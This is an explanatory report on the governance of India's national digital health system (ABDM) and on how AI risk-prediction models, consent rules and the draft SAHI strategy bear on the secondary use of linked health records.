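# Governing national digital health systems when AI analytics are added

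## What a national health data system is, and how India's works

A national health data system is the set of identifiers, registries, exchange rules and databases through which a country links its people's health records. Its everyday purpose is to let a doctor in one town see what a doctor in another prescribed, without the patient having to carry paper records between them. Researchers, planners, auditors and insurers also want the linked records, and people in the field call any use beyond treating the patient a secondary use.

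Governments and insurers now also run predictive models on these records. The models learn from past patients which patterns preceded a heart attack, a large bill or a false claim. They then give each person a risk score, which estimates the chance of the same outcome. The design of a country's system, often settled years before anyone proposed the model, heavily influences who can compute these scores, which records they can use and whose permission they need.

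### Where the records can sit

A country can copy health records into one central store, as Australia does with My Health Record. Clinics, hospitals and laboratories upload summaries, prescriptions and test reports to this national repository, where clinicians elsewhere can read them. Because a central store has a single operator, access rules and logs are fairly simple to manage. However, one breach, or one new law on access, can affect everyone's records at once.

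A federated exchange leaves each record with the hospital or laboratory that made it. The country supplies a common way to identify patients, directories of the participating doctors and facilities, and a protocol for requesting records. India's Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission (ABDM), which the government launched nationwide in September 2021, works this way.

A claims database is built from bills for care. Taiwan has one public insurer for nearly the whole population, and hospitals and clinics bill it for the care they give, so it has diagnosis codes, drugs and prices for most of the country's patients. These data are close to ideal for predicting how much a person's care will cost, but they make a patchy medical record. A claim typically shows that a laboratory measured someone's blood sugar, but not the result.

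In practice, countries mix these designs. ABDM is federated, but the National Health Authority (NHA), which runs it, also runs PM-JAY, the public scheme that pays for hospital care for poorer households and people aged 70 and over. Paying for that care requires collecting claims.

### The parts of ABDM

ABDM is built around the ABHA (Ayushman Bharat Health Account) number, a random 14-digit number, one per person, to which hospitals and laboratories attach the records they hold. ABDM also has two registries. The Healthcare Professionals Registry lists doctors and other practitioners, including those who practise Ayurveda and other Indian systems of medicine. The Health Facility Registry lists public and private hospitals, clinics, laboratories and pharmacies. Together, the number and the registries let computers anywhere in the country identify the patient, practitioner and facility a message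 concerns.

The National Digital Health Mission's *Health Data Management Policy* sets the rules for moving records. It dates from when ABDM had that older name and the ABHA number was called a "Health ID". The policy divides the parties to an exchange into health information providers, which generate and hold records, and health information users, which may ask to see them with the patient's consent. The same hospital can be both. A National Health Authority brochure lists doctors and hospitals, diagnostic centres, and public health programmes as both providers and users.

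The consent manager is a service between the provider and the user of health data. It asks the patient for permission, records the answer and passes on any withdrawal. It keeps only a log of consents, and clause 11.2 of the policy bars it from accessing, processing or storing the health data itself.

Patients use the system through a personal record app. Several private companies offer one, and the government's own is Aarogya Setu 2.0, which began as India's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. The health minister relaunched it on 29 June 2026. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026), a factsheet from the government's press office, the app lets people create an ABHA account, check in at a hospital, see their insurance cover and book appointments through ABDM's Unified Health Interface. It also already offers "AI-driven health insights", based on the records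 a user uploads and those that ABDM has linked.

The newest large component is the National Health Claims Exchange (NHCX). It carries messages about insurance claims among hospitals, insurers, patients and regulators in a standard format, in place of each insurer's own portal and paperwork. The KCDH's *NHA Perspective* (2026), a set of notes from conference talks on the mission, gives its aim as a 30-second approval: the exchange would confirm who the patient is from the ABHA number and whether the policy covers them from DigiLocker, the government's store of digital documents. By January 2026 more than 95% of the insurance industry had joined, but only a little over 600 hospitals had sent automated claims. The exchange moves claims and the insurers at the end of it keep them, so each insurer builds up a claims database of its own at the edge of the federated network. (The Press Information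 Bureau lists, among the benefits, that insurers can "design new products".)

### One blood test, from laboratory to hospital

Suppose a woman named Meena has her blood sugar tested at a laboratory in Lucknow and sees a doctor at a hospital in Delhi two months later.

At the laboratory desk, she scans a QR code with her record app. The app passes her name, date of birth and similar details from her ABHA account to the laboratory's software, and she gets a queue token. The laboratory runs the test and stores the result in its own system, where it stays. The software then links the result by attaching her ABHA number and notifying the network that the laboratory holds a report for her, but it does not send the result itself at this stage.

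In Delhi the doctor wants the earlier result. The hospital, now a health information user, sends a request through the consent manager. Meena gets a notification in her app, checks what the hospital wants and for how long, and approves. The system then generates a consent artefact, a machine-readable record of what she has agreed to share, with whom, why and for how long, and the consent manager delivers it to the parties. Before releasing the result to the hospital, the laboratory must verify the consent, including whether she has since revoked it (clause 28.2). According to KCDH's notes, the NHA cannot see the data in transit.

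There are now two copies, one in Lucknow and one in Delhi. The policy requires the hospital to use its copy only for the purpose Meena saw, to get fresh consent before sharing it with anyone else, and to delete it when that purpose ends. The hospital must also record how it uses the data, but only "to the extent reasonable". How much Meena can validly authorise by tapping a phone screen is a separate and difficult question.

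In crowded public hospitals, this process often fails at the notification asking the patient to approve the release of records. Kommuru and Agarwal (2026), in *From Infrastructure to Impact*, interviewed 15 people from government bodies, development organisations, start-ups and large healthcare companies between January and March 2026. They found that patients frequently do not know a request has arrived, and that first-time users struggle with the screens. Doctors have only two to five minutes per consultation. Where public hospitals offer free diagnostics, ordering the test again is quicker, so the laboratory would probably measure Meena's blood sugar twice. Some interviewees wanted to replace the notification with a QR scan and a PIN or fingerprint at the doctor's desk, as in India's mobile payments. Records would then reach the doctor more often, but patients would be approving the release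 of their medical history as quickly as they make an everyday payment.

### How Aadhaar enters

Aadhaar is India's 12-digit biometric identity number, and it is a different thing from the ABHA number. It comes in at enrolment, as one way for a person opening an ABHA account to prove who they are. The policy is firm that this is voluntary. Clause 1 promises that refusing to use Aadhaar will not cost anyone access to a health facility or service, and clause 16.3 obliges the mission to choose methods of verification that do not shut out people who have no Aadhaar or no mobile phone. Having an ABHA account at all is voluntary too, and under clause 16.4 no hospital may turn a patient away for lacking one. (India's Supreme Court had already restricted compulsory use of Aadhaar in a judgment of 2018.)

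Aadhaar is also used to keep one person from having several health accounts. When a clinic or app opens an account for someone who offers an Aadhaar number, it must first check whether a health account is already linked to that number (clause 17.4). This implies that the registry links Aadhaar numbers to health account numbers in some form.

In practice, enrolment has relied on Aadhaar more than the policy's wording suggests. *Ayushman Bharat Health Accounts* (2024), a written reply from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare to a member of parliament, listed only Aadhaar and a driving licence as documents that people could then use to enrol. *Awareness, Registration Status, and Perceived Barriers to Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA)* (Sharan, Singh and Singh, 2026) cites earlier work among poor communities in the Bhopal and Raisen districts of central India, where missing Aadhaar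 numbers and unlinked mobile numbers stopped people from registering, a problem that clause 16.3 is meant to prevent.

Some people may not know they have an ABHA account. During the pandemic, Indians booked vaccinations through a government platform called CoWIN, which had created 129.8 million of the 687 million ABHA accounts by 24 November 2024, nearly a fifth. The minister told parliament that CoWIN created accounts only for people who had shown Aadhaar at the vaccination site, and only after the vaccinator had taken their consent. Kommuru and Agarwal write that the platform created the accounts "without explicit separate consent". Both statements could be true if vaccinators asked one question that covered the injection, the identity check and the health account. The disagreement would then be about whether that single consent was enough.

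### What the NHA stores, and why the records still join up

Clause 26.3 allows central storage of only the minimum personal data needed to create and maintain the IDs of patients, professionals and facilities. Medical records stay at the facility that created them, and what the policy calls a person's electronic health record is a collection of links to those files. According to the ministry's 2024 reply, the NHA stores names, genders, dates of birth and similar details centrally because different systems need a "single source of truth" about identity, but it has no repository of health records. The NHA releases the identity details to other organisations on the network with the patient's consent. The list of these organisations that the ministry attached in November 2024 had 241 entries, 187 of them private, including many insurers.

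The assurance is limited, because a federated network can still have a few participants that each hold data on tens of millions of people. Clause 26.3 also lets facilities keep records at "such other entities as may be specified", so the mission could designate a large repository without rewriting the principle. Some existing participants are already large. The policy counts public health programmes as health information providers, and Tech Observer, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that the government's non-communicable disease programme, CoWIN and PM-JAY had driven much of the growth. Programmes like these run across the whole country.

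The shared ABHA number matters more than either of these. Without it, anyone combining a hospital chain's discharge table with an insurer's customer table must compare names, birth dates and addresses, and will make many mistakes because thousands of people in India share a name and clerks spell it several ways. With an ABHA number in both tables, a single database query matches them row by row. The records don't need to have been stored on one server, so anyone who obtains both tables, lawfully or not, can match them. A link to a cancer hospital also reveals something about the patient, even if nobody opens the record.

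Federation determines where the records are stored, but has much less effect on how easily someone could combine them. People who want analytics value the identification number because it makes records easier to combine. Sharan and colleagues observe that an identifier layer of this kind makes "population-scale analytics" technically feasible.

### Accounts, links and actual use

The official totals are large and growing quickly. The Press Information Bureau reported over 930 million accounts and over 1.04 billion linked records on 6 July 2026, and 964 million and 1.1 billion five weeks later. Linked records doubled in the 15 months to May 2026, according to the ministry in News On AIR's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission achieves milestone of over 100 crore health records* (2026). The table compares the recent counts with an older one from the Press Information Bureau's *More than 68.97 Cr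 ABHA have been created* (2024). The July 2026 row comes from a ministry statement in The Pioneer's *Ayushman Bharat Digital mission now one of world’s largest health ecosystems*.

| Date | ABHA accounts | Linked records | Registered facilities | Facilities using ABDM-enabled software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 690 million | 454 million | 349,000 | 153,000 | Press Information Bureau |
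| January 2026 | 847 million | 826 million | 451,000 | 219,000 | KCDH |
| July 2026 | 940 million | 1.05 billion | 533,000 | 272,000 | The Pioneer |
| August 2026 | 964 million | 1.1 billion | 547,000 | not given | Press Information Bureau |

Dividing the second column by the first gives slightly more than one linked record per account in August 2026, which for most people is far from a medical history. About half of the registered facilities used software that could create a linked record. The number of accounts is also somewhat inflated. Kommuru and Agarwal report many duplicate account creations in the dashboard data and conclude that unique active patients are "materially lower" than the headline figure.

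The July 2026 factsheet does not report how often one facility retrieves a record from another, which would be the most important figure. *Transformation of Health Systems through Digital Public Infrastructure*, by the Indian research institute ICRIER, counts linked records as usage. This is a generous measure, because the government says linking happens automatically when a patient visits an enrolled facility. Kommuru and Agarwal use a stricter scale with three milestones: creating an account, linking a record within a facility, and retrieving a record across facilities. They write that retrieval "remains extremely low". They give no figure, and could not have derived one from 15 interviews, but they explain specifically why retrieval is low, and several states show the same pattern. In Rajasthan, the public hospital software enrols patients at the front desk, and fewer than 20% of the accounts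 link to a health record. US officials can at least see how many records are exchanged. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reported a steep rise in the number exchanged through TEFCA, the federal framework for sharing health records.

Indians do use the QR check-in in very large numbers. ANI's *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026) reports 250 million outpatient registrations at 30,800 facilities by August 2026, including 73 million in Bihar, with nearly 400,000 patients a day. The government cites a study in which waiting fell from about an hour to between two and five minutes, but staff at busy hospitals told Kommuru and Agarwal that some of the queue had moved to the specialists' desks. A check-in transfers a name and a date of birth, but it does not give doctors a patient's old records.

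Patients know little about the system. Sharan and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample of 400 outpatients at a large government hospital in Ranchi, in eastern India, between May and July 2026. They found that 46.8% had heard of ABHA, 16% knew that they could open an account online or through an app, and 6% had personally created one. The national number of accounts equals about two-thirds of the population. The 6% is probably so much lower because the question missed people whose accounts had been opened by a vaccinator or registration clerk. Many account holders seem to have taken no active part in getting one. The incentives encourage this. Kommuru and Agarwal describe a payment of 20 rupees per ABHA account and want the government to reward record linking instead.

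Private providers are the largest gap. Of the 152,544 facilities using ABDM-enabled software in December 2024, 131,065 were government facilities and only 21,479, about one in seven, were private. Kommuru and Agarwal found mostly financial reasons for this. A mid-sized provider pays an estimated 3 to 5 million rupees to connect its existing software, and no regulator requires it to. Patients pay nearly half of India's health spending out of pocket, and a digital record brings little benefit to a clinic whose patients pay cash. In Maharashtra, field teams persuaded small clinics to join, but the clinics reported few tangible benefits after the teams left. Karnataka, with its concentrated urban market and professional networks, has done better.

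Software vendors are waiting for laboratories to ask for ABDM features, but laboratories aren't asking because they see no demand from patients. By 18 June 2026, the government's incentive scheme had paid over 1.07 billion rupees to hospitals, compared with 29.5 million to diagnostic centres, laboratories and pharmacies combined. Of the providers involved in Meena's care, her laboratory in Lucknow may well be the least likely to be on the network.

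Some states tried to make ABDM mandatory, but medical associations fought back and courts issued stay orders, according to KCDH's notes. The national strategy has since turned to persuasion. The NHA is not a regulator, so it could not have compelled anyone. Kommuru and Agarwal therefore recommend that the insurance regulator route every health claim above a set size through NHCX, and that PM-JAY admit only hospitals that use it. If India takes that advice, private hospitals will join the record network chiefly because insurers and the state pay them through it.

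## What AI risk prediction adds to stored records

A health record stores what clinicians observed or did, such as a test result, diagnosis, prescription or bill, while a risk score estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. Doctors have used simple scores for decades, for example adding up points for age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack. Newer models use a person's whole diagnostic history to estimate the chance of a thousand diseases at once. An organisation that holds linked records can run such a model on everyone in them, including people who haven't seen a doctor for years.

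### Training, scoring and acting

Three separate acts lie between a stored record and a decision about a patient, and rules on health data often run them together.

To train a model, developers use the past records of many people, along with what happened to those people afterwards. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its estimates fit the outcomes. The developers usually have no interest in any one person and can often work without names. Scoring means running one person's record through the finished model. Whoever does this needs the record and must know whose it is for the result to be useful. Acting is what someone then does in response to the score. A clinic might call the patient in for a scan, an agency might send an investigator, an insurer might raise a premium, or a doctor might ignore the score.

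Training a model and scoring people with it can affect different sets of people. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on the records of about 400,000 British volunteers and then used it, unchanged, to score 1.9 million Danes whose records had not been used in training. A person who keeps their records out of training can therefore still be scored, using patterns learned from other people's records. A volunteer whose records helped to train the model may never receive a score from it.

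| Act | What it needs | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Many people's past records, often without names | People in the data, if details leak from the model; later, everyone the model scores |
| Scoring | One identified person's record | That person, once anybody sees the score |
| Acting | A score, and some power over the person | That person, and others waiting for the same care or money |

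A regulator can permit one of these acts and forbid another. For example, it could let hospitals train models and score patients for treatment, but bar insurers from refusing people coverage because of their scores. A rule that covers only training, such as a requirement to remove names from the training data, does not limit scoring.

### A score is new health information

In the earlier example, a hospital in Delhi requested Meena's blood sugar result from a laboratory in Lucknow. Suppose her linked records also show a prescription for blood pressure tablets and two visits for stomach pain, but none of her doctors has diagnosed anything serious. An organisation holding those records runs a model that estimates she has a 14% chance of a serious illness within five years. People will treat that number as a fact about her health, although it didn't come from a clinician or a laboratory test.

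Meena knows about the blood test because she gave the sample, but the score is computed elsewhere. In ABDM, she would see the score in her app only if the organisation that computed it also linked it to her ABHA number as a record. A hospital might do that, but an insurer running a model on its own claims data has little reason to.

A risk score can also be far more sensitive than any of the data used to calculate it. Shmatko and colleagues traced how Delphi-2M estimated one participant's risk just before the participant was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer at 68. Earlier digestive diagnoses had raised the estimated risk of that cancer 19-fold. A rule that hides cancer diagnoses from some users of a record would have had no effect, because the record did not yet contain one.

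Meena would also find the score hard to dispute. If the laboratory mixed up her sample, she can have the result corrected and ask for a new score. But staying well wouldn't show that 14% was wrong, since 86 of every 100 people with that score are expected to stay well. Only someone with data on many people's outcomes can check the number, by testing whether the model is well calibrated. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) gives the standard definition of calibration: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the event.

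### One million people and one model

In an invented example, an organisation scores a whole population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 (2%) will fall ill within five years. Its model flags 80% of those who will fall ill (80% sensitivity) and 10% of those who will stay well (90% specificity).

| | Will fall ill | Will stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 |
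| Not flagged | 4,000 | 882,000 | 886,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

If 2% of a population will fall ill, and a model flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, 14% of the people it flags will fall ill. People who stay well outnumber those who fall ill by 49 to one, so most flags go to them. A flagged person is about 31 times as likely to fall ill as an unflagged person, but a flag does not mean that the person will probably fall ill.

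Overall accuracy does not show how useful the model's flags are. The model is right about 898,000 people, or 89.8%, but a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 98%, because only 2% fall ill. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the illness is among the people scored. It is 14% in this population, but it would be two-thirds in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients were going to fall ill. A developer can therefore quote correct figures from a hospital trial and still mislead a government that wants to score everyone.

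Suppose first that a flag triggers a check-up. Doctors examine 114,000 people and find 16,000 who need help, or about one in seven. The other 98,000 lose a morning and perhaps worry, and a few have further tests that carry risks. The check-up corrects the false flag, because the doctor finds nothing and records that. The 4,000 people the model missed are in mostly the same position as they would be without it, unless a doctor takes the lack of a flag as a reason not to worry.

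If the flag leads to a refusal of insurance cover or a benefit, the 98,000 people flagged wrongly lose something they may badly need, because of an illness they were never going to have. An insurer doesn't discover these mistakes because it doesn't see the people it refused staying well. Among the 886,000 people it accepts, fewer than one in 200 falls ill, so the model seems excellent when judged by the insurer's own records. Refusing the 16,000 people flagged correctly is arguably worse, because they will need the cover, and a more accurate model would lead to more of these refusals.

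The same arithmetic gives a rule for where to set the flag. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on someone who would have fallen ill, *C* the harm of acting on someone who would have stayed well, and *p* the person's risk. Acting does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the benefit of early treatment is 20 times the burden of a needless check-up, it makes sense to examine anyone with a risk above 1/21, or about 5%. When a payer uses the risk to refuse payment, the benefit goes to the payer and not to the patient. No threshold therefore makes the refusal good for the patient, and the payer's best cutoff is unrelated to the patient's.

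### What the models can do

Delphi-2M remains a good guide to what long diagnostic histories can predict, because Shmatko and colleagues tested it on people from another country. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word, by replacing words with 1,256 diagnoses plus death, each with the person's age when it first appeared. Delphi-2M estimates a daily rate for every possible next event and uses those rates to estimate the time until the next one. It also takes account of sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol. Run repeatedly, the model simulates a person's future health for up to 20 years.

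The training data came from 402,799 members of UK Biobank, a cohort whose medical records researchers can study. The team held back the records of another 100,639 members to check the model. It then tested the model on diagnoses that both groups received in a later year, and on the Danish national registers, where a personal identification number links records much as the ABHA number does in India.

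The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who gets the disease than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among people of the same sex and similar age, Delphi-2M's AUC averaged 0.76 across diseases in the held-back group, and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It averaged 0.69 on the later year of British data and 0.67 on the Danish data, although the Danish records lacked information on smoking, alcohol and weight. For death the AUC was 0.97. Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use.

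These averages are well below the invented model's performance. Its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.93 if the scores of the ill and the well follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplification. Under the same assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.76 and the same specificity has a sensitivity of only about 39%. In a million people of similar age, it would flag about 106,000, of whom some 7,800 would fall ill, and it would miss more than 12,000 others who would fall ill. Some diseases are much easier to predict than the average, but for asthma Delphi-2M's predictions were little better than those based on age and sex alone.

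Chance accounts for much of the error in predicting one person's illnesses. When Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to simulate people's lives from the age of 60, about 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for a guess from age and sex alone. This advantage was even smaller after 20 years. The forecasts for the whole group were far better, and simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. This makes a model like Delphi-2M more useful for planning how many dialysis machines a district will need than for making decisions about one resident.

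For predicting diabetes, a patient's whole recorded history did worse than one blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months. Insurance claims usually lack test results, so predictions based on claims alone usually can't use HbA1c.

The model also learned patterns in how the records were collected. For diseases that only hospitals record, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher for people with any hospital records than for people without them. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some arises because researchers had hospital data for only some people. UK Biobank's members are also whiter, richer and better educated than Britain as a whole. India's linked records have a bigger gap in who they cover, because relatively few private providers use ABDM software. A model trained on those records would probably learn who goes to government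 hospitals as well as who gets ill.

Shmatko and colleagues suggest that models of this type could inform healthcare providers, insurers and policymakers, and argue that such uses "require less regulation" than treatment decisions. The argument holds for totals, such as the number of cancer cases in a region over the next decade. But the model calculates those totals from a rate for each person, and an insurer that has these rates can use them individually. A safeguard would have to cover how the insurer uses them.

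Newer work has moved towards larger and more commercial datasets. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters, which was about the best size for 400,000 people's records. A larger model needs data from more people, which gives developers a strong reason to seek national databases. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) uses nationwide insurance claims. Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) uses past medical events to predict emergency visits and hospital stays. It also compares later heart-related costs for a theoretical group of 82,963 people on GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide. Its risk scores are directly relevant to deciding who should get these expensive drugs.

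Newer methods don't always give better probabilities. A study of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of simulated tables, compared three of them with five established methods. It used simulated patients whose true risk was known and four real clinical datasets. The new models did not reach well-calibrated risks with less data than penalised logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and helped mainly with the smallest samples. The practical advice is to recalibrate a model on at least 500 local patients where the population differs from the one used to develop it. A state government buying a vendor's model built on patients in Mumbai could ask for this before using it.

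### Predicting cost in place of need

A well-calibrated model can still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the standard example, commercial software of a type that US health systems applied to about 200 million people a year. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that gave extra nursing and easier appointments to people with complex needs. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

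The researchers had medical records as well as claims, so they could compare the score with how ill people really were. The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic conditions (4.8 against 3.8). The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, owing to poorer access to care and other barriers. Because the score predicted cost, it understated Black patients' need. Ranking patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those automatically chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

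The researchers worked with the software's maker to train a version that predicted a mix of health and cost instead, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the maker's parent, telling it to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through decision tools in patient care. The rule requires hospitals and insurers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits, although the fault in the 2019 case was in the output the developers chose to predict.

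The researchers could detect the error only because they had data on both claims and illnesses. An Indian model trained on claims would have a similar problem, because poorer households may delay care or go without it, and insurers have no record of much of what patients pay out of pocket. A low predicted cost in a poor district could reflect either good health or the lack of a nearby hospital.

### What India runs, and what it plans

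India's largest medical AI deployment helps doctors diagnose over video on eSanjeevani, the government's free telemedicine service. *Adoption and utilization of India's eSanjeevani national telemedicine service* describes two ways patients use it. People with a smartphone can call a doctor directly. Others visit a local health centre, where a community health officer assesses them and, if necessary, connects them to a doctor at a larger hospital.

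The decision-support tool works from a form listing the patient's symptoms. Follow-up questions depend on the patient's age, gender, language and earlier answers, and the doctor then sees a list of possible diagnoses. According to *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani*, the developers took 220,000 usable records from 64 million past consultations and found 29,000 distinct symptoms, which they cut to 115 for training. By 2025 the form covered 300 symptoms. Expert clinicians checked the symptoms, the logic and the suggested diagnoses before the tool went live. The abstract reports that the tool improved diagnostic precision but gives no figure. Wadhwani AI, the non-profit institute that describes the tool as its own, lists 31 diagnoses, so the tool can't suggest the right one for a patient with any other condition.

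The tool estimates what is wrong with the caller today rather than forecasting, but it still involves training, scoring and acting. It was trained on the records of past callers, it uses the form to score the current caller, and a doctor decides what to do. This arrangement tolerates errors about as well as any, since the doctor is already talking to the patient and can ignore a bad suggestion within seconds.

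Official figures differ on how many consultations use AI diagnosis recommendations. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) reports that 282 million consultations have had AI-generated diagnosis recommendations since April 2023. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same total for consultations up to November 2025, but counts only 12 million of them, about 4%, as "aided specifically by AI-recommended diagnoses". The larger number probably includes every consultation held while the tool was available. Neither document reports how often the recommendations were correct or led doctors to change their diagnosis.

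The tuberculosis programme uses a predictive model to flag patients at high risk of a bad outcome when they start treatment, so that staff can give them closer attention. The Press Information Bureau reports a 27% decline in adverse outcomes after nationwide deployment. This is a before-and-after figure, and other improvements in the programme could account for some of it. Because a flag prompts closer attention, a false alarm takes some extra nursing time.

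ABDM is due to add more of these tools. *'Smart doctor' powers digital health push* (Sharma, 2025) reported that the government planned to put a tool from AIIMS New Delhi, the leading public medical institute, into nearly 70,000 public and private hospitals. It would analyse a patient's details and suggest a care plan for long-term conditions. In October 2024 the NHA also agreed with the engineering institute IIT Kanpur to build a platform for testing health models on data from ABDM's partners. The platform is meant to use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends back only the updated parameters. This suits a network whose records stay where they are, but it does not determine who may later use the finished model to score people.

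Plans for the wider Ayushman Bharat programme, which includes PM-JAY, tend to focus on payment. In November, Business Today's *Ayushman Bharat gets an AI makeover* (2026) listed automated claims, digital medical records and AI-based monitoring among the proposals. PM-JAY already uses AI to look for fraud. *AI Hackathon Winners Boost Ayushman Bharat Claims Processing* (2026) reported that in May the NHA and its partners gave prizes for tools that sort clinical documents, detect findings in scans and identify forged documents. A tool that reads a patient's scan to check a hospital's bill assesses the patient's health on behalf of a payer. If it finds something the hospital missed, somebody has to decide whether to tell the patient.

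AI will also increase the volume of records. At an NHA meeting on 5–6 November, officials saw a voice tool that turns doctor-patient conversations in several Indian languages into notes. Makhana Mornings' *India’s AI-scribe push needs a test beyond faster notes* (2026) reported that doctors would approve each note before it joined the patient's ABHA account. Clinics that now record almost nothing could start producing detailed notes, and any error that a hurried doctor approved would then be included in the data behind every later risk score.

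### SAHI's risk tiers and monitoring

The ministry published its strategy, SAHI, in February 2026. It had set up the drafting committee only on 8 January, under Sunil Kumar Barnwal, chief executive of the NHA. The other twelve members included the national drug regulator, a Google executive and the president of an association of private healthcare companies. Going by the affiliations listed, nobody on the committee came from a patients' organisation or the insurance regulator.

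SAHI's main recommendation is to classify health AI by its potential for harm, based on its clinical use, how independently it operates, how many people it reaches and how it affects patients' outcomes. Systems in higher classes could face stricter requirements for evidence, human oversight, audit and monitoring. However, the strategy doesn't list the classes, set thresholds for them or name a body to assign products to them.

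The strategy's few examples of how uses might be tiered are worrying. Clinical decision support "could receive stringent oversight", while administrative tools could face minimal compliance, and claims management is listed among the low and moderate-risk uses. A hospital using the model with 114,000 flags to offer check-ups would therefore fall under the strict regime. An insurer using the same model to sort claims might fall under the light one, even though its errors harm patients far more and nobody corrects them. Other passages support treating claims tools more strictly. The preface names eligibility decisions and insurance claims among the uses that must be accurate, explainable and equitable, and the glossary defines risk classification by harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever writes the tiers will have to choose between these approaches, and one of the strategy's principles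 favours responsible innovation over "cautionary restraint" when other things are equal.

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare asks for sensitivity and specificity suited to the intended use, subgroup tests to detect bias, and prospective trials for higher-risk systems. Sensitivity and specificity alone would not reveal the 14%, so a buyer also needs to know how common the illness is among the people being scored.

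The ministry recommends continuous monitoring after deployment, particularly of higher-risk systems, for falling accuracy, drift (a decline in performance as patients or practices change), bias, errors and misuse. The findings should inform decisions to update, revalidate or withdraw a system. This advice is sound but difficult to follow on a federated network, because someone has to learn what happened to the people the model scored. If a hospital in Delhi scores Meena and she later falls ill in Lucknow, the Delhi hospital won't know unless it retrieves the Lucknow record, and hospitals rarely retrieve each other's records.

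The strategy describes itself as a guiding framework "rather than a prescriptive or centralised mandate". Health is a matter for India's states, and private providers deliver most care, so a ministry document could hardly bind them all. Of its 32 recommendations, only the first, on classification, contains the word "must", and it doesn't specify who must act. The strategy cites the 2025 national AI governance guidelines, which state that there is no immediate need for a separate AI law. Legal duties on personal data come mainly from the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act), which the government is bringing into force in stages.

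A health department that buys a model has more direct control, because it can use the contract to require classification, local recalibration and monitoring, and to ban using the scores to refuse anyone care. SAHI recommends rewriting public procurement rules to put more weight on outcomes and safety, but contract terms would apply only to tools that governments buy, and private insurers mostly buy or build their own.

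## What consent can and cannot authorise

Most of ABDM's safeguards depend on the patient's consent. Under clause 9.1 of the National Digital Health Mission's Health Data Management Policy, a participating organisation may collect or process personal data only with the consent of the person the data describes, and must ensure that the consent is valid. A hospital that wants to run a risk model on Meena's records would therefore have to ask her first.

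### The policy in force and its tests

Two texts of the policy are in circulation. The original dates from December 2020. Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's *Draft Health Data Management Policy* (2022) revised it for consultation in April 2022 and is marked "draft" on every page. ABDM's website still hosts the original, which uses the mission's former name, so that is the version to apply unless the NHA adopts the revision. The clauses on consent (9 to 11) and sharing (28 to 30) have the same numbers in both.

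The 2020 policy calls the system "purely voluntary", and the draft drops "purely". The 2020 policy's opening clause promises that nobody will lose access to care for refusing to use Aadhaar. The draft's opening clause omits this promise and asks government facilities and programmes to move gradually towards assigning everyone the same number "for providing any benefit".

The DPDP Act has its own tests for consent, which are close to the policy's and will bind organisations from 18 months after the rules of November 2025.

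| Test | Health Data Management Policy | DPDP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Meets the Contract Act's standard for free consent | Free and unconditional |
| Informed | Notice of purposes, data, recipients, retention and how to withdraw | Notice of the data, the purpose, and how to use one's rights and complain |
| Specific | Given for a particular purpose | Given for the purpose in the notice, and only for data necessary to it |
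| Clear | Clearly given | Unambiguous, through a clear affirmative action |
| Reversible | As easy to withdraw as to give | As easy to withdraw as to give |
| Proof | The organisation must ensure that the consent is valid | The organisation must prove notice and consent in a dispute |

Under the Contract Act of 1872, consent is free when it does not result from coercion, undue influence, fraud, misrepresentation or mistake. The Act also presumes that one party can dominate the other's will if age, illness or distress has affected the other's mental capacity. This may well apply to a patient in severe pain at a hospital desk.

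The policy is stricter than the Act about warnings. Before processing sensitive data such as health records, an organisation must tell the person about any operation likely to cause significant harm (clause 9.4). The policy's definition of harm includes losing a service or benefit because of "an evaluative decision about the data principal", meaning the person the data describes. That fairly describes refusing someone a service or benefit because of a risk score, so an organisation that planned to do this would have to warn people when asking for consent.

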